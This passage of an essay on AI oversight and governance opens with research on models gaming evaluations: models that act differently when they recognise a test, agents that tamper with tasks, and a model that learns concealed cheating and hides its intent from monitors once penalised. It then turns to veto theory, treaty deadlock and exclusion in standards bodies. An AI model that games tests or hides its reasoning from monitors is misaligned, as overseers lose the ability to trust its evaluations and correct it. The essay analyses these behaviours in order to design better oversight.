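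METR's account is the best independent one, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse, and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report, though METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the work. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

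### Models that recognise a test

A model can game a test without tampering with it if it recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. In September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably in a test. When the researchers edited this reasoning to change a model's belief about that, the model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested than when it did not.

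Anthropic found something similar that month in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. These experiments are stronger evidence than a model's remark that it might be in a test, because the researchers changed the model's apparent awareness and observed the effect. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer, more capable models are probably at least as good at recognising a test.

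A system can game a test without any plan to deceive. Hochberg describes an experiment in which the biologist Charles Ofria tested self-copying computer programs and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parent. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves during it. They were far too simple to intend this. It happened because the test removed the fast copiers that behaved the same way inside and outside it.

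Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the company's diesel cars to cheat on laboratory emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a test, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers working with West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring emissions with portable instruments as they drove the cars, and published the results in 2014.

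When American regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update. The company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017 that its engineers had also used an update to make cars better at recognising a test. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper answer. The regulators needed both the road measurements and the power to withhold approval to get that confession.

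An AI oversight body could copy the road test by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. This would be harder than testing a car, because a car produces exhaust whenever the engine runs, while a model might do something dangerous once in a million conversations. Investigators would have to read a great many private conversations to find it.

### Penalties that select for concealment

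Developers often penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving. The monitor then reports less misbehaviour, which may mean that the model has stopped misbehaving or that it has learned to avoid the monitor. Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when each outcome is likely.

In his model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for passing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is impossible. Cheating costs it k, and concealment costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d₀ and concealed cheating with the lower probability d₁, and a cheat that it catches earns nothing. Open cheating is therefore worth 1 − d₀ − k to the agent, and concealed cheating is worth 1 − d₁ − c − k. Concealment pays better than open cheating when

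d₀ − d₁ > c.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and k and c are both 0.05. Open cheating is then worth 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.60. Honest effort earns nothing on an impossible task, so training pushes the agent towards concealed cheating. As the agent switches, the monitor goes from catching 90% of the cheating to catching 30%, and a developer who looks only at the monitor may conclude that the penalty has worked. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to make it worthless.

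The penalty works better on tasks the agent expects to solve. If honest work reduces the payoff by 0.2, success is worth 0.8, more than the 0.60 from concealed cheating. With these numbers, the agent works honestly if it puts the chance that a task is impossible below 25%. Penalties are therefore most likely to produce concealment on tasks like those on which the OpenAI agents misbehaved.

A heavier penalty makes open cheating even less attractive compared with concealed cheating, and it deters concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than it wrongly flags honest work. Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the fault that makes it possible. Concealed cheating then loses the agent 0.10 whether or not anyone notices. But developers can repair only the faults they know about. They can also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a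 task is impossible. In the example, that reward would have to exceed 0.60, and someone would have to check some of the reports so that the agent did not give up on tasks it could solve.

The argument has some experimental support. In a study Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, it still cheated but stopped revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence because the agents discussed their tampering openly in their written reasoning, and Hochberg accepts that the incident does not establish that earlier penalties had taught them to hide it. The mathematical model also assumes that the costs of cheating and concealment are known, but nobody has measured them for a real system.

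Because of this risk, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a piece of training. But after the July attack, it began to expand the automated graders that judge how an agent completed a task. If these graders lower the reward when they detect misbehaviour, they impose the kind of penalty Hochberg warns about. However, OpenAI is also having them reward agents that identify a broken task or stop safely.

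Hochberg proposes checking such fixes with a second monitor that the developer never uses in training or in choosing which version to release. Suppose both monitors catch 90% of open cheating, but the first catches 30% of concealed cheating and the second catches 70%. If agents cheat openly in 1,000 runs, each monitor flags 900. If the agents switch to concealed cheating, the first monitor flags 300 and the second 700. If two-thirds of the cheating had stopped and the rest had stayed open, both would flag about 300. Hochberg wants developers to report incidents, fixes and the results of such checks to an independent body. That body would need to keep the developer from getting access to the second monitor, because a model trained to satisfy it could learn to evade it too.

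## Vetoes and deadlock

A board with honest members and reliable test results can still fail if its members cannot agree. The risk depends on how many people can veto a decision, how far apart their views are, and what happens if the board does nothing.

A veto is the power to prevent a change by refusing to agree to it. A person or a group can hold one. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, has a veto over the company's releases.

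### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory in his book *Veto Players* (2002). He asked which changes to the status quo every veto player would accept. An additional veto player can shrink that set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. The set also tends to shrink as the players' views move apart.

Suppose an AI company must allow 2 weeks of outside testing before each release, and each of three people can veto any change to that rule. Their ideal periods are 4, 6 and 10 weeks, and each will accept any period closer to their ideal than 2 weeks is. The first accepts up to 6 weeks, the second up to 10 and the third up to 18, so they can all agree only on a period between 2 and 6 weeks. Adding a fourth person with a veto who wanted 3 weeks would narrow that range to between 2 and 4. If the fourth person wanted 1 week instead, they would reject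 any increase and the other three would reject any decrease, so the rule would stay at 2 weeks.

A fourth player who wanted five weeks would make no difference, because a player in the middle accepts any change that all the others accept. Counting veto players can therefore be misleading if their positions are ignored. Deadlock also depends on the status quo. If the current rule required 20 weeks of testing, all three original players would want to shorten it and could agree on many shorter periods. Deadlock is least likely when everyone dislikes the current arrangement, which may be why reforms so often follow disasters.

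Tsebelis tested the theory on labour laws in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose coalition parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws on working time and conditions. Coalition parties can trade one law for another, but a board deciding on a single release has much less to trade.

### What happens if nobody decides

A board member's veto can restrain a company or protect it, depending on what happens if the board doesn't act. If the company needs the board's approval to release a model, a member with a veto can keep the model off the market. If the company may release the model unless the board objects, that member can protect the company by blocking the objection.

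Most AI oversight today has the second kind of default. OpenAI's committee has to act to halt a release, and when the White House could not agree on an order to create a federal AI regulator, companies carried on without one. American drug regulation has the opposite default, since a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

A default of no release changes who has to persuade the others and who gains from delay. If a company may instead launch when the oversight body hasn't responded within thirty days, a member who wants the launch can win by prolonging the discussion. But a default of no release isn't always safer, because it could hold back a model that is less dangerous than the one already in use.

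### Nine members and three decision rules

Suppose each member of a nine-member board independently votes to approve a release with probability 0.8. If approval takes k votes, its probability is the sum, for every j from k to 9, of

C(9, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁹⁻ʲ,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of nine. The first column of results below comes from this formula. The second assumes that members vote in three blocs of three. In the last column, members are independent again, but the company may release the model unless k members vote to stop it.

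| Votes needed (k) | Release, if the company needs the votes | The same, with three blocs | Release, if opponents need the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 74% | 51% | 99.97% |
| 9 (unanimity) | 13% | 51% | Over 99.99% |

Under a simple majority, the default makes no difference, because one side or the other always has five votes. Under unanimity, the company gets its release 13% of the time under one default and almost always under the other, even though the members' opinions are the same.

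Now suppose the model is alarming enough that each member votes to stop it with probability 0.8. If stopping it takes all nine votes, the company still releases it 87% of the time.

When members vote in blocs of three, a seven-vote rule requires all three blocs to agree, because two blocs have only six votes. If all nine members always voted together, the probability of approval would be 80% under every rule. Correlated views therefore make deadlock under unanimity less likely, but they also make agreement less informative, because nine members who have read the same company briefing may all be repeating one mistake.

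If approval must be unanimous, a single member who always votes no blocks every proposal. That member could be the only one who has understood the danger, or could be working for a rival.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

Requiring a unanimous vote to approve something dangerous can lead to worse decisions, even though it lets one worried member block approval. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which models a jury whose members each have a private, imperfect impression of the evidence. If conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else votes to convict. A juror who realises this may infer that the others saw strong signs of guilt, and vote to convict despite having doubts, but the others may have voted to convict for the same reason.

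The same reasoning applies to a nine-member board that must be unanimous to approve a model. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each member's private reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time, and members want to approve only if they are at least 90% sure the model is safe. If everyone voted according to their own reading, the board would approve a dangerous model about once in two million cases. But a member with a worrying reading who assumes the other eight had reassuring ones should vote to approve, because eight readings against one make the odds of safety 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1.

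If every member reasons like this, members no longer always vote honestly. In the model's equilibrium, where no member can do better by voting differently, members with a worrying reading still approve about 46% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, members vote honestly | 0.00005% | 13% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 0.64% | 36% |
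| Six of nine votes | 0.31% | 91% |

With six votes required, members in this example have no reason to vote against their own reading. The board then approves fewer dangerous models than it does when the rule is unanimity and members vote strategically, and it approves far more of the safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that as a jury grows, the chance of a wrong verdict falls towards zero if the rule requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, but not if it requires unanimity.

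Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). In groups of three or six, each participant saw one coloured ball as a hint about which of two jars it came from, and the group then voted on the jar. Under the unanimity rule, participants whose ball suggested the jar that stood for innocence voted to convict more than a third of the time in groups of three and almost half the time in groups of six. Individuals behaved roughly as the theory predicts.

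The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. It predicted that larger unanimous groups would wrongly convict more often than smaller ones, but they did so less often. Some groups held a non-binding poll before the real vote. Most participants revealed their information honestly in it, and the groups tended to follow the result. Another political scientist, Peter Coughlan, showed in the same year that jurors who can talk first have no reason to hide what they know, provided they share similar standards of proof.

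Members of a safety board can talk before they vote, so strategic voting is probably a smaller danger for the board than the table suggests. The board could reduce the danger further by having members write down their assessments before they hear one another's. That would not help with a member who wants the company's goodwill, because that member has a reason to misreport in the written assessment too.

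### The Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to make a rule or open an investigation. Congress chose this design after the Watergate scandal so that the party in power could not use the commission against its opponents. But it also lets three commissioners from one party block almost anything, and when they do, the result is usually no rule and no penalty.

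In 2023 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to apply an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to candidates who use AI to fake an opponent's words or actions. In June the commissioners split three to three on whether even to invite public comments. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, argued that they lacked the power to do what the petition asked, because the law forbids candidates to pose as speaking for an opponent, which is different from lying about one. Public Citizen filed a second petition with a fuller legal argument, and in August the commissioners voted unanimously to invite comments.

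In September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, the FEC declined to write a new regulation. Instead, it issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses, and left disputed cases for later. The interpretation needed at least four votes, so this was a compromise rather than a deadlock. But the first split had delayed the decision, and the compromise didn't require campaigns to label AI-made material.

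The FEC then lost the ability to decide any disputed cases. One commissioner resigned in January 2025, President Trump removed another soon after, and Dickerson left at the end of April. That left three members, one short of a quorum, and another resignation in October left two. The commission still had no quorum at the end of 2025.

Under a fixed four-vote rule, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against action. If each commissioner supports a measure independently with probability 0.8, it passes 90% of the time with six members, 74% with five, 41% with four and never with three. A president or Senate can therefore stop an oversight body from acting by leaving enough seats empty, without persuading any of its members.

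The Federal Communications Commission, which decides by simple majority, moved faster. In February 2024, weeks after automated calls used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary, it ruled that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-made voices. The vote was unanimous, so the voting rule doesn't explain the speed. The law was also clearer because it already mentioned artificial voices.

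### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed rules for them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Any one party can veto a proposal by objecting to it. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them accepted it. Governments often vote in blocs, which makes agreement more likely than that.

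In 2021 the parties agreed to keep talking but not to negotiate a treaty, according to The National's *UN talks fail to reach agreement on killer robots* (2021). Two years later they told a group of government experts to report by 2026. The group had ten meeting days a year and also had to adopt its report by consensus, which Stop Killer Robots criticized in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The minority could therefore weaken the report and then block whatever it recommended.

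In 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the experts' draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such resolutions need only a majority, but they are not binding.

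The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for a five-day review conference. On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia kept out observers including the European Union, and delegates continued talks informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

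On the other side, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the number in favour at "some 100". These states could probably have begun negotiations under almost any voting rule short of consensus.

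*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the last night. It describes the text changing step by step until the least willing party would accept it. Much of the account concerns closed meetings, so outsiders can't fully check it, and Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| When | Text under discussion |
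|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, the convention's usual form of binding agreement |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate", by consensus, an instrument |

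On the morning of 21 November the parties adopted the last version. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. That decision will also require consensus, so any opponent can use its veto again.

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for targeting decisions made by machines. The legal disagreement is genuine, but Russia and the United States also have military reasons to object. Both are developing such weapons and want more freedom to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

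It is hard to say how much blame each country deserves. Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" itself, and once one party rejects every serious proposal, another party's veto makes no difference. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text on its own.

Defenders of consensus usually argue that a treaty adopted by a majority of countries without the main military powers would cover few of the weapons, because most of those countries don't have them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The treaty's supporters softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

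The convention's history partly supports this defence. In 1995 its parties adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons, before armies had come to rely on them. AI-assisted drones are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. As armies grow more dependent on autonomous weapons, the countries that have them gain more from the status quo and will probably accept fewer rules. Deadlock leaves development unrestricted, so two more years of talks would probably make agreement harder.

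Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. Governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and agreed on a treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China, which have some of the largest armies, stayed out. Five European countries near Russia later decided to withdraw when they felt threatened. The treaty still achieved much more than continued deadlock would have. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller countries from acquiring them and suppliers from selling to those countries. It would also weaken the objectors' veto, which depends on how much the majority needs their signatures.

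### The case for an ethics veto

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) call for more vetoes in AI governance. They argue that nobody has the power to enforce the ethics statements and risk assessments that universities and companies produce, so military uses go ahead even when people have foreseen the harm. Responsibility is spread across researchers, funders and buyers, and an institution that refuses military work loses money to one that accepts it. A documented review can make matters worse by letting people feel that they have done their duty.

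Their remedy is a committee that can block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. In their example, a university committee has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. It has 30 days to decide, and a veto needs five of the eight votes. It may act only on risks defined in advance, such as use in weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews each veto every year.

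The default in this example favours deployment, so a four-to-four tie lets the transfer go ahead. If each member were equally likely to vote either way, the committee would block 36% of transfers, while a rule that required five votes to approve would block 64%. The two community representatives can't block a transfer without three more votes, although according to another part of the paper, affected communities should hold the veto directly.

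The paper's mathematical model assumes that vetoes work, so it can't show that they do. Without a veto, the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of n institutions is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each one coordinates with the rest. With the paper's values of six institutions and α = 0.95, that share is 13%. With a veto, the model sets it to 100%. If the committee reviews every project under rules designed to prevent 80% of the harm, the model then puts the remaining harm at 20%. If the committee could enforce only a quarter of its decisions, the same equations would put the remaining harm at 80%.

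The historical precedents are more useful but support a narrower conclusion. American review boards for medical research have a real veto, since researchers can't begin a study without their approval. But these boards protect the people in a study and have no say over how others later use its findings, which is what Sahoo and colleagues want to control. Export licences do cover later uses, and their default is refusal, but governments issue them and are unlikely to refuse their own armies.

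The International Atomic Energy Agency, the paper's third precedent, can inspect nuclear sites and report violations. It can only refer a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions, so the veto protects violators allied with one of them. The paper describes the consequences of a violation as automatic, but it also acknowledges this gap in enforcement and that North Korea faced limited consequences for leaving the nuclear treaty in 2003.

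A veto at one university may also just move the work to another, leaving in place the competitive pressure that the paper sets out to remove. Funders could reduce that pressure by requiring committees everywhere, but military agencies are among the largest funders and have little reason to do so. The paper's argument is most convincing where one institution controls something its rivals can't easily replace, such as a frontier model that no competitor can match.

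Critics also fear that a government could take over such committees and suppress research it dislikes. Sahoo and colleagues answer that the alternative is no governance at all, with militarisation certain to continue. That claim is overstated, since export controls and some company rules already exist. The design they propose is a better answer, because narrow triggers, published reasons and appeals make an abusive veto easier to spot and reverse.

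### Vetoes in a superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with nearly the opposite default to the weapons talks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side could block them. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus.

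If the two countries disagreed about loosening the ban, it would stay in force. The draft also keeps the council small because fewer vetoes make the rules easier to change. In the weapons talks, by contrast, 128 governments have vetoes, and disagreement leaves everyone free to build the weapons.

For new dangers, the default is instead the looser limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the tighter limits would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved them, so either country could restore the looser limits by doing nothing. The drafters could instead have emergency limits last until both countries agreed to lift them, but then a country that benefited from a mistaken limit might keep it in place permanently.

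A fixed limit can also become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this. If some of that research continued despite the restrictions, a deadlocked council would allow more capable models every year without voting to do so. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

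Rules that expire would force governments to keep them up to date. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that enforce international rules through a tamper-resistant processor. A few major states would all have to sign each update, which might last three months. If they failed to agree on the next one, the chips would lock down.

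That default would give every signing state the power to shut down much of the world's AI. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the signers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension required two of three signatures, two states could still combine to make demands of the third.

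Aarne and Petrie also consider a middle default, in which expired chips would still run ordinary software and existing AI but could not develop new frontier models. Refusing to sign would then do much less damage, so it would be a weaker threat. They expect this default to be technically very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

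## Exclusion of minorities and dissenters

A board can avoid deadlock by lowering the number of votes it needs to make a decision, but it can then ignore more of its members. Ignoring them may be unfair, and it can also deprive the board of their knowledge.

### Four points of exclusion

Exclusion can happen when someone hands out the seats, sets the agenda, counts the votes or writes the record.

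A board deciding whether to release a model that can break into hospital computers may have no member who has worked in a hospital. The people excluded may even be a majority of the public. Austin complains that a few executives and officials are deciding American AI policy in private, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

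Someone with a seat on an oversight body may still be unable to get a question discussed. If the chair asks only whether to release a model this week or next, a member who thinks the company should never release it cannot vote for that option. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping issues off the agenda is a form of power, and that researchers miss it when they study only who wins votes.

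Some members can speak but not vote, and others have votes that never change the result. If the minutes leave out a member's objection, the people who act on the decision may believe everyone agreed.

### Losing a vote and never winning one

Every contested vote has a losing side, so losing a vote is not in itself exclusion. If nine members each vote yes or no independently and with equal probability, a given member has about a 64% chance of being on the winning side of a simple majority vote, and about a 1 in 435 chance of losing six votes in a row.

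Suppose a nine-member oversight board has five members who always vote together and four who always oppose them. Under simple majority, the four hold 44% of the seats but win no contested vote. The five may always be right, but they don't have to check by listening to the four. If the five also meet beforehand and agree to vote with the majority among themselves, three of the nine members can control every decision.

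If a proposal needs six votes to pass, the four can block any proposal but need two members from the other side to pass one. Their veto can stop a dangerous release only if the default is no release.

### The price of a higher threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side they would be on in later votes. That person expects to lose something when others impose a decision on them. This "external cost" falls as the voting threshold rises, and reaches zero under unanimity, because anyone can then refuse. But a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, since bargaining takes longer and each holdout can demand concessions. The best rule minimises the two costs combined, and it need not be simple majority.

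The table shows this for a nine-member board, with invented costs.

| Votes needed | Cost of imposed decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total | Cost of failing to act | Total with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 6 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 22 | 57 |
| 7 | 15 | 18 | 33 | 35 | 68 |
| 8 | 8 | 35 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| 9 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 150 |

If we count only Buchanan and Tullock's two costs, the board should require seven votes. The last two columns reflect an objection the political scientist Douglas Rae raised in 1969, that people also lose when a group fails to do something they wanted. Including that loss lowers the best threshold in this example to five.

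Rae counted a person as disappointed when a proposal they opposed passed or one they supported failed. If nine members vote independently and are equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, each is disappointed 36% of the time when five votes are needed to pass it, 39% with six, 45% with seven and 50% under unanimity. Michael Taylor proved the same year that, under assumptions like these, simple majority minimizes disappointment.

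Those assumptions rule out a permanent minority, so the result doesn't apply to a board where the same four members always lose. It also treats a wrongly approved release and a wrongly delayed one as equally bad. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would choose higher thresholds for decisions that could hurt them badly. A board could apply this idea by using a simple majority for routine updates and requiring seven votes to approve a release that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

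### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act leaves many technical details to private standards bodies. A company that follows a standard approved by the European Commission is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. A joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk AI systems.

The committee, JTC 21, publishes no membership list, so for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who described themselves, or were described by others, as members.

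| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The sample may be unrepresentative, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention the committee on LinkedIn. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. They acknowledged that most came from industry, but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work.

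A year later, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. That is not far from the campaigners' count, in which 45% of the sample came from outside corporations and consultancies. Counting seven of the 24 consultants as "independent" would have raised that share above half. The questionnaire results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders can't check who counted as independent.

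EU law guarantees organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses a place in the standards process, and the EU helps fund their participation, but they can't vote on the standards. National delegations vote, and the national committees behind them include few civil society members. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two among 89 members in Britain and put the share in France at 4%. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One anonymous participant said that people from seven countries who made much the same point all had the same line manager.

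Large companies also have an advantage in setting the agenda, because European drafts often start from international standards, and the consumer and union representatives in the European process have no automatic right to attend the international one. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization has 48 participating members, while the ITU, a United Nations agency, has 194 member states.

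But companies don't always get the standards they want. Some pushed for Europe to adopt an international standard on AI management, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it dealt with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The small-business representatives also lead the working group on risk and quality management standards, and consumer representatives have experts in all the working groups.

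A representative with a seat also needs time and money to use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that most experts consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time required. One nonprofit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents took nine months. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only on AI.

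The committee's other weakness is that it doesn't publish its minutes, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what without permission. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue because the standards become part of EU law.

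In its reply to her that February, the Commission had already argued that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It had also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban company employees, but the committee could list its members' employers without banning anyone.

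In her decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted the Commission's efforts to involve civil society. Two days later, her office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. Better records would help show whether the committee's membership affects its work. When the Commission replied in February, none of the AI Act standards had taken legal effect, so nobody could say whether the number of industry representatives had weakened them.

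### Countries outside the main AI initiatives

In September 2024, a UN advisory body reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 of the UN's 193 member countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and no more could have, because one initiative was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The absence of the 118 is harder to explain, although the count left out regional efforts such as the African Union's.

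The UN has since created two bodies meant to include everyone. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which first met in March 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). It released its preliminary report in July, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the report's science as "drawn from every region" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva days later, bringing together governments, companies, academics and civil society (allAfrica, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says new co-chairs are planning the next meeting.

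All 118 countries therefore now have a place in a global dialogue on AI. They can put their concerns on its agenda and into its record, but the dialogue can't regulate a company or bind a government. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls for cooperation and concrete implementation, but no binding decision. Companies and a few governments still decide whether to release frontier models.

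### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Participants in a test of an AI model can also have little control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied three joint tests by ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes and recorded which institutes designed each test and which ran the models.

Kenya is the network's only African member. In the second exercise, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, in July 2025, they also created new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and received credit as co-authors. But there is no record that Kenya ran a model in any exercise. Singapore and Britain led the third exercise, ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring tools. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the speakers best placed to notice its mistakes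 had little control over it.

A shortage of money doesn't fully explain this division of work, since there is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running models in these exercises. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects, which they describe as a mapping rather than a census. Only two gave African evaluators a high degree of independence, and in both, the evaluators controlled the computing resources as well as the design. Independence and control of computing are partly linked by definition, because Adan and colleagues' definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. But a lack of hardware wasn't always the obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer graphics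 card in Barcelona, and its African co-authors received credit only for collecting images.

None of the twelve projects documented access to a model before its release. Their findings could therefore influence later versions, but not the original decision to release.

### Information that only one member has

Even a board that gives everyone a seat and a vote may not learn what each member knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in an experiment published in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate was the best when all the evidence was considered, with eight good points and four bad ones.

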